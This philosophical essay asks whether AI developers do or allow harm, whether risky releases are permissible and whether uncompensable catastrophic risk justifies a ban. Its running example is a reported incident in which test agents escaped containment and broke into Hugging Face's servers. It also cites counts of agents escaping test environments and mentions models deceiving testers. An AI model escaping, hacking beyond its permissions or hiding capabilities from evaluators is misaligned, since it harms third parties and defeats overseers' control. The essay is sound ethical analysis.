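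Eggert does not want to treat the victim as merely unlucky, like someone caught in a landslide, because harming a person who has a right not to be harmed should have moral consequences, such as a claim to compensation. She also doubts that a machine could violate rights without being a responsible agent. She thinks programming it to behave as if it had duties would not be enough, because it still would not recognise moral reasons as moral reasons. She tentatively proposes a further category, "autonomising". Harm in this category might matter morally as much as harm a person does, but we would still distinguish, as we do when someone allows harm, between what the person does and what merely happens.

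The proposal describes well what is odd about the situation, but it leaves open how hard autonomising is to justify. Eggert also sees a danger in treating delegated harm differently. Suppose the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. If pushing him is wrong because of something about the person who pushes, a robot that is not a moral agent might be permitted to do it. People could then make a forbidden act permissible by handing it to a machine. She suggests that one way to avoid this is to focus on the victim's rights. Quinn and Woollard already do so, at least in part, since the authority they defend belongs to the person whose body is at stake. That authority gives us good reason to treat a developer as doing what its agents do, at least where no other person has chosen the harm.

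Eggert discusses another view, on which the people who set a system going are at fault for the harm it causes. They are reckless if they knew of the risk and negligent if they did not. She worries that this view underestimates how far the system's acts are its own. In OpenAI's case, though, part of the agents' conduct can be traced to their training. Axios reports that the company found models had sometimes received rewards after getting results by means it had not intended, which can reinforce the behaviour. A person's crimes may not be his parents' doing even if they raised him badly, because he can reflect on what he learned and reject it. If Eggert is right that present systems can't appreciate moral reasons, it is doubtful that their "choices" break the link between the developer and the harm.

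### When a user chooses the harm

Suppose instead that criminals had bought access to a closed model, one that runs only on its developer's servers, and had tricked it into attacking Hugging Face by posing as security testers. The damage could have been the same, but somebody would have chosen to cause it. We usually think that a person who freely and knowingly decides to cause harm is the one who produces it. If a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife, we attribute the stabbing to the customer, not to the shop that sold the knife. On this view, the criminals initiate the sequence that leads to the harm, and the developer enables it by supplying the means.

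Woollard's chain of substantial facts is not enough to establish this verdict. The developer's release of the model, the criminals' instructions and the model's attack are all positive facts, so the chain looks as unbroken as it did in July. The criminals' free choice must therefore matter for some other reason, and Scheffler's account of responsibility suggests one. If each person has the job of regulating their own conduct, the criminals cannot pass that job back to the company that sold them a service. This implies that the company has not committed the break-in in the way they have, but not that it has no responsibility.

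An intervening choice has this effect only if the person understands what she is choosing. If someone asks an agent to tidy her files and it deletes a hospital's records, she has not chosen that loss. Her instruction starts the task, but the harm comes from the system acting against everyone's wishes, so the developer cannot put it down to misuse. Nor did any outsider choose the intrusion in July. Some people had left credentials exposed online, and some software had flaws, but these weaknesses don't make the intrusion the act of the people responsible for them.

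The developer of a closed model is also more involved than the knife seller, because its own machines carry out every instruction and it can close the criminals' account at any time. Before it learns of the attack, it enables the harm. If it goes on running their instructions after it finds out, it seems to sustain the harm, because it keeps the harmful sequence going. The developer is not excused for continuing just because the criminals chose to attack.

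### Harm that nobody chose

AI could also do harm even if nobody misuses it and no system disobeys. Banks, hospitals and ministries might each hand over more decisions to AI systems to save money, until no institution could work without the systems or correct them. Each institution would have acted sensibly, but people would still have lost control of much that matters to them.

Climate change has a similar structure. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh proposes that an agent can do or allow a harm only if its behaviour could make a difference to the outcome. A single person presumably makes no perceptible difference to the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but the signatories of the Kyoto Protocol together do. A government that pays for coal-fired power stations also seems to be doing harm. By the same standard, a hospital that buys one AI system may contribute nothing to the loss of control,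 while a developer that supplies thousands of institutions may contribute a lot.

The customers' decisions are a weaker defence for that developer than the criminals' decision would be, because no customer chose the result or could foresee it from a single purchase. Even so, premise 2 is weakest on this route. The harm depends on how thousands of people respond to one another, and it may involve several companies' products. A developer that knows the pattern and keeps expanding its sales arguably helps to sustain it. A small developer, or one with no reason to expect the pattern, may only have enabled it. Unruh's test also allows an awkward defence. If no single company made a difference, each could say that it had neither done nor allowed the harm, although together they had produced all of it.

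### Letting oneself do harm

A developer can often still prevent a harm after starting the sequence that leads to it. Jason Hanna describes a woman who puts poison in a teapot in the morning. Her victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she lets her earlier act become a killing. Hanna calls this letting oneself do harm.

Hanna and Ingmar Persson noticed that our judgements about such cases seem to conflict. Suppose the woman has time either to warn her victim or to save two strangers from drowning. Most people think she must warn the victim. But if her silence would merely allow a death, she should presumably save the two strangers. Now suppose two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by running over a stranger trapped on the road. Most people think she must not do it. But if keeping silent were as bad as killing, she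 would be choosing between killing one person and killing two. Her silence therefore seems harder to justify than ordinary cases of allowing harm, but easier to justify than killing.

Charlotte Unruh treats failing to prevent a harm one has set in motion as a form of allowing harm, with an extra duty attached. The woman who put poison in the pot wronged the people she endangered, so she owes them a special effort to prevent the harm. This duty is strong enough to put her own victims ahead of strangers, but not strong enough to permit a new killing. Persson suspects that special concern with one's own wrongs is only a "repulsive moral self-indulgence", a wish to keep oneself free of guilt. Unruh's account partly answers him, because it bases the duty on what the woman owes her victims rather than on her own moral record.

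The poisoner might be blameless, for example if someone else had put arsenic in a jar marked "sugar". Unruh thinks the poisoner must still hurry back once she finds out, even if two strangers need her help elsewhere. This duty is harder to explain by a past wrong, so Unruh relies instead on Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own but still ought to take some responsibility.

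Unruh extends the idea to institutions. A country or company can remain the same agent while the people in it change, so a country that caused warming lets itself do harm if it fails to limit the damage, even if it has stopped adding to its emissions. A developer that released a model in good faith and later learns that it is dangerous is in much the same position. If it does nothing, it lets itself do harm, unlike a donor who declines to pay for safety research. It has to try to withdraw or repair the model, even if the money would do more good elsewhere, and it should not wait for proof. Unruh imagines a woman who may have put arsenic instead of sugar in the tea. Even if she is only 75% sure that it was arsenic, she may at least go back to pour it away rather than save five strangers from poison they have already taken.

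Even to delete a stolen model that thieves have installed on a hospital's computers, the developer may not disable the computers and kill patients. The teapot comparison also makes a company look better than it should if the company keeps selling access to a closed model it knows to be dangerous. The woman put the poison in once, but the company runs the model again for each customer. That is closer to pouring more tea, and it counts as doing harm whenever a new request leads to injury.

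OpenAI's decisions before the intrusion fall on both sides of this line. When staff let the test continue on 27 June, the company was at most letting itself do whatever harm that test would lead to. On 7 July it started testing again, and the agents reached the internet the next day. Restarting the tests was a new act, so OpenAI initiated the sequence that reached Hugging Face. The repairs it had made and its leaders' ignorance of the message board are relevant to how much we should blame it, but they do not make the restart an omission. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

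General ignorance of the danger is an even weaker excuse. In May 2026, METR published a count of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all supplied models and information for the count. In the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A frontier developer that runs a similar test with weak containment now knows what may happen, so if its agents break out, the charge will be recklessness rather than negligence.

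## Is it wrong to expose everyone to a risk that may never come about?

Most AI models never cause a catastrophe, so the argument against their developers has to explain what is wrong with taking a risk that may never cause harm. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares releasing a powerful model to a taxi ride. You are in a taxi with two members of your family when it reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. If he jumped without asking and landed safely, most people would still think he had wronged his passengers.

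Philosophers disagree about why. Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that people have a right against risk as such, in addition to their right not to be harmed. David McCarthy defends a right against risk, though he thinks other considerations can override it. John Oberdiek argues that such a right would protect your freedom to shape your own life, because someone who imposes a risk on you closes off options that used to be safe, even if you never come to harm. His explanation fits AI well in one way, since nobody can move out of reach of a global catastrophe. It fits the taxi less well, because the main complaint of a passenger who slept through the jump is surely that he could have died, not that he lost a safe crossing.

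The argument about AI can succeed even if Thomson was right. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) describes a man about to walk down an office corridor where, unknown to him, a hungry bear is roaming. The bear gives him an objective reason to stay in his room, but he has no subjective reason to, because nothing he knows counts against going out. A developer that believes its system might kill people is more like a man who has heard growling. Even if people have a right only against being killed, the developer has a subjective reason not to build the system, and that reason gets stronger as the chance of killing them rises. If the system turns out to be harmless, the developer has violated nobody's right to life, but it may still have acted wrongly.

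### Why we may drive and cook

A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid almost everything people do. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and anyone who cooks for friends might poison them. Sven Ove Hansson treats this as a central problem for any theory of risk, as do Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff. Hansson would permit a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers, for example, accept risks from one another, and all of them get to travel. But a few frontier AI companies endanger billions of people who do not endanger them in return, so a company would have to show that the benefits of its models make the arrangement fair anyway.

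Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, derives a permission to take small risks from Woollard's defence of the doctrine. Our bodies and belongings would hardly be ours if morality forbade every use of them that might hurt someone. The permission holds only if the risk is small enough and a ban on that type of behaviour would seriously restrict the person's life. Cooking on a gas hob meets both conditions, but dropping stones from a balcony for fun fails the second because giving it up would be no great sacrifice.

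A ban on dangerous AI would burden a developer more than a ban on stone-dropping would burden the man on the balcony. But Unruh thinks we should describe the banned behaviour as narrowly as we can while still picking out the same type of risk. Under that description, the developer would have to give up only systems that might escape human control, not all AI or software. Its engineers would still have full use of their bodies and most of their skills. Even if the ban were a serious restriction, the developer would also have to show that the risk was small.

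### The trouble with a cut-off

An obvious way to set a limit on acceptable risk is to forbid any act whose chance of killing innocent people is above some fixed level. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raises a problem for this rule, which Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe that you should kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims but must never kill someone who endangers others by accident, and you cannot tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

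Suppose you may shoot someone only if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%, and that chance is 9% for each of two skiers. Then you may shoot each skier, considered alone. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 17%, so it seems that you may not shoot both.

Removing the cut-off does not save an absolute rule. Huemer points out that if any chance of breaking the rule forbids an act, almost every act is forbidden. If only certainty forbids it, the rule almost never applies, because we are hardly ever certain.

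With AI, the same difficulty arises across releases. Suppose that regulators allow any model with less than a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that companies release 20 models with a 0.5% chance each. Every release passes, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 safely is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, so the total risk is about 9.5%. If the models instead share one hidden flaw that makes either all of them lethal or none of them, the total could be as low as 0.5%. However, later models are usually more capable, and may be riskier than the first.

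We could apply the cut-off to the whole series instead, but then we have to decide whose acts belong to it. Huemer illustrates the difficulty with criminal trials. If each jury must take account of the risk of convicting an innocent person that all earlier juries have run, the standard of proof will soon rise so high that nobody can be convicted. If each juror counts only the trials he has sat on, the standard will depend on who is on the jury. A similar problem arises if five AI companies each release four of the 20 models. Each company imposes a total risk of about 2%, which is within a 5% limit, but together they expose the public to a risk of nearly 10%.

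Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the cut-off by asking what each individual can object to. Each skier can complain about the 9% chance that you are killing him unjustly, but not about the other skier's 9%, so you may shoot both. Huemer replies that a rule of this kind can permit a massacre while forbidding a smaller risk. If the limit is 10%, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but he may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% chance of death.

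Whatever we make of that objection, the reply does not help AI companies, because all 20 models endanger the same people, while the skiers are different people. Each of us can therefore object to the whole 9.5%, or at least to the share one company is responsible for. Huemer notes that risks to a single person add up even on the individual view. He thinks such cases are rare, but they are normal in AI.

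Tarsney instead judges each choice separately. In his view, you may shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, because you are making two choices, one about each man. But if the only shot available would hit both, you are making one choice and may not fire. He admits that this is counterintuitive. Applied to AI, his view would let a company stay within the limit by dividing a dangerous programme into enough separate decisions, which a limit ought to prevent.

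Seth Lazar's approach uses no cut-off. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain in *The Paralysis Argument* that we first rank the possible outcomes by how strongly our moral reasons favour them, so that killing a person ranks below failing to save one, and then weight each outcome by its probability. Huemer also recommends giving moral reasons finite weight, so that a 1% chance of breaking a rule counts 1% as much as certainly breaking it. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that even an absolutist can handle risk with ordinary expected utility theory.

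The 20 releases are easy to handle if the reason against killing has finite weight. A 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, and splitting a programme into smaller decisions does not remove them. But a large enough benefit can then outweigh the reason against killing, and Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about moral constraints. Premise 1 is compatible with this, since it is only the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If it is ten times harder, a developer's reason not to add half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe is as strong as a donor's reason to remove five points, provided both would have to give up the same amount. Smith and Jackson's problem is much more serious for someone who thinks that developers must never take any chance with people's lives, whatever the benefit.

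### How much risk is tolerable?

Experts differ widely on the size of the risk. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When asked about the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI, they gave a median answer of 10%, although that is only one way it could happen. Participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute were asked more narrowly about extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median AI expert put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, put it at about 0.4%. Estimates therefore vary with who is asked and how the question is worded, and both sets predate the systems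 involved in the July attack.

Even a figure near the low end is high by the standards of other industries. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an activity should normally impose on a member of the public. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person's risk is 100 times that limit if it all falls in one year, and about ten times the limit if it is spread over a decade. The comparison is rough, because engineers can often check their estimates against accident records, and there are no such records for AI catastrophes. It also leaves out that everyone would die together, which most people would regard as a further reason for caution.

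Häggström accepts that some risk must be tolerable. If a model had a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, he would not object, because he probably runs a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He takes that figure seriously but would not base a ban on it alone, because theorists still disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. If 10¹⁶ future people were counted too, the same one in a million risk would give ten billion expected deaths, but Häggström has come to think that counting them is an impractical detour when AI may threaten people alive now.

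The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He argues that many other things could wipe us out and that AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure, but says his limit is far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He also warns against applying a number like Aaronson's to each release separately. If each model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

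Aaronson gives the best available reason for accepting the gamble, since he weighs lives against lives and not against profits or convenience. But under the doctrine the exchange is less favourable than it looks, because a developer would at most allow the deaths if an asteroid or a natural pandemic killed everyone, whereas it would do the killing if its own system were responsible. Unruh discusses a case from MacAskill and Mogensen, who take it from Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian when stopping would cost more lives among its patients. Buying it would improve everyone's chance of survival, yet it seems wrong. Unruh explains that the constraint against doing harm applies to each harm a person may do, even if benefits make up for it. A company whose product causes one cancer and prevents another still has a reason not to cause the first.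 So even if AI made all of us safer overall, its developer would need a stronger justification than the net saving of lives.

A weakness in Häggström's argument is that his double-digit figure seems to be an estimate of the risk from AI development as it is now going, while the decision he discusses is whether to release GPT-5. One could accept that figure and still think that GPT-5 added almost nothing to the risk. The surveys have the same limitation, since they asked about AI in general. The absence of a catastrophe since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 proves little, because a driver who jumps the bridge at a 1% risk will also usually land. To judge one release, we need to know how much risk it adds, both directly and by speeding up work on its successors.

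Häggström thinks developers should have to show that this amount is small before they release a model, but he argues that their present tests cannot show it. Testers can try only a few of the situations a model will meet, and a model capable of deceiving them might hide what it can do. If he is right, his demand for proof comes close to a ban on the most advanced models, at least until someone invents better tests. A developer could object that nobody can prove a new technology safe. In 1945, physicists set off the first nuclear explosion without completely ruling out that it would ignite the atmosphere. A later report judged this very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström uses the case as a warning, since the physicists were right but did not yet know it. The demand need not be for certainty, but a developer that cannot say whether its model adds one chance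 in a hundred or one in a million cannot justifiably call the risk tolerable.

### Would the doctrine forbid everything?

MacAskill and Mogensen think that anyone who takes the doctrine seriously faces a much more general problem with risk. When you drive to a shop, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a moment's delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg. Sooner or later, a trip like yours causes one person to be born instead of another. That person will drive, and some of her descendants will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened. Your trip will also prevent accidents that other people would have caused. You can't tell who will die or who will live, but over the centuries both groups will probably be large.

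If you had sat still at home, people would also have died who might have lived, but arguably you would only have allowed their deaths, whereas by driving you do harm. You might reply that the trip saves about as many people as it kills. MacAskill and Mogensen answer by imagining a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you win a dollar and either save a stranger's life or kill a stranger, and you have no reason to think saving more likely than killing. Most defenders of the doctrine would say that you must not roll, because a chance of saving someone does not make up for an equal chance of killing someone. But then, it seems, you must not drive either, and you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

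MacAskill and Mogensen offer this conclusion as a reason to doubt the usual constraints on harming, not as advice on how to live. They think people who keep those constraints can best avoid the conclusion by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the distant future.

Unruh rejects two easier solutions. The first is to say that harms so remote are not really things the driver has done. But the driver can foresee that there will be victims, even if not who they are. If you know that a chemical will one day turn poisonous, you have a reason not to pour it into a well, even if you have no idea whom it will hurt or when. The second is to treat driving as one of the small risks that Unruh's permission covers. This fails because some serious harm is almost certain.

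Her own answer is that the trip does not increase anybody's risk. She compares three cases involving a bridge over a motorway. In one, Ann puts a rock on the rail, from which it will probably fall onto the traffic. In another, she finds a rock there and leaves it. In the third, she swaps the rock for an identical one, which is just as likely to fall but will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car. If that happens, Ann has done harm to the person it hits. But the swap does not increase any driver's risk, so the reason against it is much weaker than the reason against putting a rock there in the first place.

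Driving to the shop is like swapping the rocks. For any future person, your trip is as likely to prevent her early death as to cause it, so her risk stays the same. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, makes the stronger claim that when an act raises nobody's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, the doctrine gives us no special reason to stay at home.

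One might object that somebody will still die because of what you did. Unruh answers with the case of an officer who must distribute vaccine from one of two stores, each of which contains some contaminated vials. He chooses the second store because it involves less paperwork. Different people fall ill than if he had chosen the first, but his choice doesn't change anyone's chance of falling ill, and it seems permissible. The victims may be owed compensation, but that doesn't show that he should have chosen the first store.

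Unruh's answer is convincing about driving, but it requires us to decide which harms count as the same harm. She says the ambulance creates a new danger rather than rearranging an old one, because running people over is not the same as leaving accident victims without help. A critic could draw an equally fine distinction in the driver's case, between deaths caused by people who exist because of the trip and deaths caused by people who would have existed without it. Unruh needs a principle that rules this out. It may be enough that the future victims have no reason to care about this distinction, while a pedestrian has good reason to care that a new vehicle in town will not stop for him.

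A developer that trains a system it may be unable to control creates a new danger. Hugging Face was in no danger from the agents in OpenAI's tests until OpenAI restarted those tests in July. That danger had a known source and a route to its victims that we can describe, and it was not offset by an equal chance that the agents would break in and do Hugging Face some good. AI models also have countless remote effects, as a drive to the shop does. For example, a chatbot that keeps someone talking for an extra minute may change who is born next year. On Unruh's account, we can leave such effects out of the case against the developer and still count the chance that its system escapes and kills people.

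## Should an activity be banned when its victims could never be compensated?

When OpenAI's agents break into another company's servers, OpenAI can pay for the repairs. If an AI system kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay compensation or receive it. That difference seems to be a reason to ban building such systems, and not just to hold developers responsible for the damage afterwards. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, developed much of this reasoning in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), though his examples were assaults, factories and drivers with epilepsy.

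### Why not let people do harm and pay for it?

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around that person. He asks why we ever forbid others to cross it, when we could let them cross if they compensate the victim. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. If someone takes your car and fully compensates you, it isn't obvious what you still have to complain about.

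One answer is that a general rule allowing people to cross boundaries if they pay compensation would let them set the terms that suit them best. Suppose you would rent me your garden for a party for $100 or more, and I would pay up to $500. If we bargain, we will settle on a price in between. If I may use the garden without asking and compensate you, I pay $100 and keep the whole gain.

Another reason to ban some acts, even if their victims would be compensated, is the fear they cause. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month and that, if he does, he will give you $2,000, which fully covers the injury. You would still spend the month afraid. Paying the people whose arms he breaks does nothing for those who were frightened but never attacked. No particular attacker owes them anything either, because what frightens them is a system that permits attacks. Few people would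 feel this kind of fear about losing a car if they knew they would be paid for it. Nozick concludes that the public has an interest in prohibiting acts that people would fear even if they were sure of compensation.

Finally, no amount of money can make up for some injuries. A rule that allows such injuries only if the victims are fully compensated therefore forbids them in practice.

Nozick does not want to forbid every boundary crossing the victim has not agreed to. People would fear punishment for accidents, and we would lose some valuable activities whose victims nobody can identify or reach beforehand. He sets out three policies for risky acts: prohibit the act, permit it if the person compensates anyone actually harmed, or permit it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. He admits he has no precise rule for choosing among them.

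The argument from fear is a weak basis for banning dangerous AI, because it makes the ban depend on how afraid the public is. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction will not fear one. But Nozick also describes a man who consults tea leaves to decide whom to punish. If he does this only once in ten years, hardly anyone will be afraid of him, yet other people may surely stop him, because his method is too unreliable for deciding whom to punish.

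### Which harms from AI can money repair?

Nozick's reasoning gives little support for banning AI systems whose worst effects are like the July intrusion. OpenAI did not plan to enter Hugging Face's servers, so it could not have negotiated a price in advance. It can, however, pay for the investigation and the repairs. The same is true of most outages, faulty code and lost income. Nozick also worries about people who take risks they could not cover, and the damage might be more than a company can pay. Requiring companies to hold enough money or insurance would deal with that problem while restricting everyone's freedom much less than a ban.

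Death is harder to compensate, because money paid to a dead man's relatives restores nothing to him. Nozick suggests that people could sell, while alive, the right to any compensation that would be due if someone killed them. If the compensation were $1 million and the chance of death were 1 in 10,000, a buyer would offer at most $100, which the seller could enjoy now. Nozick concedes that this does not fully compensate anyone who dies. It pays people for bearing a risk, and money may not be able to do more than that.

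People would survive a permanent loss of control to AI, and some of them might be rich, but they would have lost the power to decide how they live. Victims can normally demand compensation, in court if necessary. People who could not compel the AI systems to do anything would have no such claim, and the systems could take back whatever they gave. The case for prohibition is therefore nearly as strong here as it is for death, but only if the loss is permanent. If hospitals and ministries had handed too many decisions to AI but could recover them at great expense, money could repair most of the damage.

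After an extinction there would be no relatives or courts, and nobody would buy a right to a payment that could never be collected. The only option left is to pay everyone alive in advance. In the online discussion of one such scheme, *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai*, a commenter says that he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but that if he already had $50 million he would refuse any sum. If everyone has to agree to the price, one such person can block the scheme. The total would also be impossible to pay. At the commenter's rate, a 1% risk costs $62,500 per person, or $500 trillion for eight billion people. Poorer people might accept less, but a developer could hardly defend the risk on the grounds that most of its victims were poor.

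So both of Nozick's policies that permit an act if compensation is paid fail for extinction. This doesn't yet prove we should ban every act that could lead to extinction, because some risks may be too small to need either payment or a ban.

### Who is wronged by extinction?

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which people die out, from being extinct, the state that follows. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is. Torres calls such positions equivalence views and, with some qualifications, holds one. Other philosophers think being extinct is a further loss, because it rules out all the happiness, art and knowledge that later generations would have had.

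Torres distinguishes the two views with two imaginary worlds, one of 11 billion people and one of 10 billion. A catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion people in each, so humanity survives only in the first. If one man caused both catastrophes, then on an equivalence view he did nothing worse in the second world. Someone who believes that extinction involves further losses may think the second crime incomparably greater.

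The constraint against killing doesn't require us to settle this. In both worlds the man has killed 10 billion people, each of whom had a claim that he should not. The victims are people who were alive, not people who will never be born. Even most of those who would welcome a world without humans accept that killing people to bring it about would be wrong. David Benatar, who thinks it is better never to have been born, approves of extinction only if people choose to stop having children, not if somebody kills them. If an AI system honestly persuaded everyone to remain childless, it would cause extinction without violating the constraint against killing. People who believe in further losses would still regard that outcome as a disaster, but they would need some other principle to condemn it.

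The two worlds also show that the lack of anyone to compensate matters less than it first seems. In the first world, a billion survivors could receive something for the loss of their families and could put the man on trial, but the 10 billion dead are as uncompensated as they are in the second. A developer's promise to pay for any damage is therefore worthless to most victims of a catastrophe well short of extinction. Mass death is enough to raise the case for prohibition, and extinction adds only that nobody could enforce even the partial remedies.

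However, extinction may make the argument from fear a little stronger. People often console themselves in bad times by thinking that it is not the end of the world. Torres points out that people who saw extinction coming would not have this consolation, and might suffer a despair that other disasters do not cause.

### Why we allow trains and cars

If the chance of a death that nobody can compensate were enough to justify a ban, we would have to ban trains. Nozick notes that a railway or a mine may put a passer-by at as much risk as a forced game of Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers, yet society allows the railway and forbids the game. Anyone who wants to ban dangerous AI but keep cars has to explain why the two should be treated differently.

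The most obvious difference between AI and driving is the number of people at risk. This supports a much stricter limit on risk for AI than for a single driver, but not a different kind of rule. A pedestrian killed by a car loses his life just as completely as he would in a global catastrophe, and his complaint against a 1% risk of death is no weaker because nobody else shares that risk. Cars also kill a great many people in total. The limit must be stricter for AI because a chance of death that is negligible for one pedestrian can mean thousands of expected deaths when everyone shares it.

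It matters more that the deaths would all happen together. After a fatal crash, the family can sue, the police can investigate, and engineers can redesign the junction. A society that permits driving can find out how dangerous it is and change the rules, but only because most people survive each accident. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. This is the best reason for treating AI differently from driving. It does not rule out every risk of extinction, however tiny, but it does mean that a developer cannot rely on later compensation or correction, and so has to establish that the risk is acceptable before taking it.

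The people exposed to a risk may also benefit from the activity. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends. The bargain isn't perfectly fair even for ordinary risks, since a child who dies in an accident has never had a comparable benefit. AI companies offer no such exchange of risks, but they might claim that the public gains something much larger in return. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and his models suggest that existing people would often do well to accept even a high probability of catastrophe. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this support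 for haste "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery shows that the benefits need not be trivial, as they are in Russian roulette. But surgeons ask their patients first, and they operate on one patient at a time. A gamble that makes sense for a woman of 85 with a failing heart could be a terrible one for her great-grandson, and a developer would impose it on both. Nozick's point about the price also applies, because a company that goes ahead without asking decides alone how much risk the public bears and how much of the gain it gets. Large benefits weaken the objection to a risk, but they don't entitle the company to make that decision for everyone.

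People who dislike the risk cannot escape it, whereas a pedestrian can keep off the motorway and a family can sometimes move away from a factory. So we cannot infer that people accept the risk from their failure to avoid it. But the lack of escape is, on its own, a weak reason for a ban. We permit cars and planes, even though small children cannot avoid traffic and hardly anyone can live where no aeroplane passes overhead.

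The case against dangerous AI therefore depends on a combination of features. The deaths would come all at once, so the usual remedies would fail. Because so many people are exposed, only a very small risk could be tolerable, and the benefits cannot excuse a larger one unless those people have some say. Few activities that we now permit have all of these features, and railways certainly do not.

### What should the ban cover?

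The argument supports a ban on training or running AI systems that could plausibly kill people on a vast scale or permanently take control from them. The ban should last until developers can show that the risk is very small. A permanent ban on all AI would go much too far. The argument gives no reason to forbid the many systems, most of those in existence, that threaten only harms money can repair, or to keep forbidding a dangerous type of system once somebody has found out how to make it safe.

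This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may seem unfair to a company whose system might turn out to be harmless. Nozick raises the same issue about people who punish wrongdoers privately. Others might stop a private punisher because they know his method is too dangerous, or because they do not know that it is safe. Nozick thinks a person may announce that he will not let anyone punish him until someone has established that he did wrong. It seems at least as reasonable for people who have done nothing wrong to refuse to let anyone gamble with their lives until someone has established that the gamble is safe.

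The main danger of such a ban is that officials would abuse it. One commenter in the apocalypse-insurance discussion objects that charging companies in advance punishes them for harm that someone merely expects, and gives lawmakers discretion they could use against activities a free society should allow. This worry is more serious with a ban. The best protection is to define the forbidden systems narrowly and to state in advance what evidence would be enough to lift the ban.

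Another question is who has the authority to impose a ban. Suppose several companies each run a risk just below the limit, but their combined risk is far too high. Nozick thinks that people without a government would have no way of deciding which companies may continue, and no right to choose among them. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls his account of when we may forcibly stop risky acts "radically mistaken", and blames the method of reasoning from a world without states. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's wider attempt to justify the state fails at every step. One can accept both criticisms and still use Nozick's distinction between harms that money can repair and harms that it cannot, because within a country there is already a government that licenses railways and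 closes mines.

Nozick's difficulty returns between countries, because AI companies in different states endanger the same people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would postpone AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, until they had developed and put in place proper safeguards. This partly meets the demand in that year's public statement against superintelligence. Banning everyone also avoids having to choose which companies may continue. The proposal acknowledges that the world would forgo some useful AI and that enforcement could open the way to authoritarian rule, though it rates that danger below the one on the present course. The risk of authoritarian rule matters here because a lasting tyranny could also be a permanent loss of control.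 If enforcing the ban were as likely as AI to produce such a tyranny, the argument from uncompensable harm would also count against the ban.

### Would developers be owed anything?

Nozick thinks people sometimes owe compensation to those whose risky activities they forbid. A driver with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If we bar him from driving to make ourselves safer, we put him at a disadvantage in a society where almost everyone drives, and we should help pay for his taxis. We would owe him only enough to remove that disadvantage, not whatever he would have charged to give up driving voluntarily.

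Nozick thinks that neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using a cheap but very dangerous process owe him nothing, because he can still earn a living in other ways, as everyone else does. An AI company is much more like this manufacturer than like the driver. It can sell safer systems, and its engineers can find other work. Describing its work as making software, which is an ordinary thing to do, does not change this, because almost any dangerous activity has some harmless description. Nozick observes that even Russian roulette can be described as having fun. He therefore asks whether the ban leaves a person worse off than people normally are, and losing the most profitable of several options does not leave anyone worse off in that sense.

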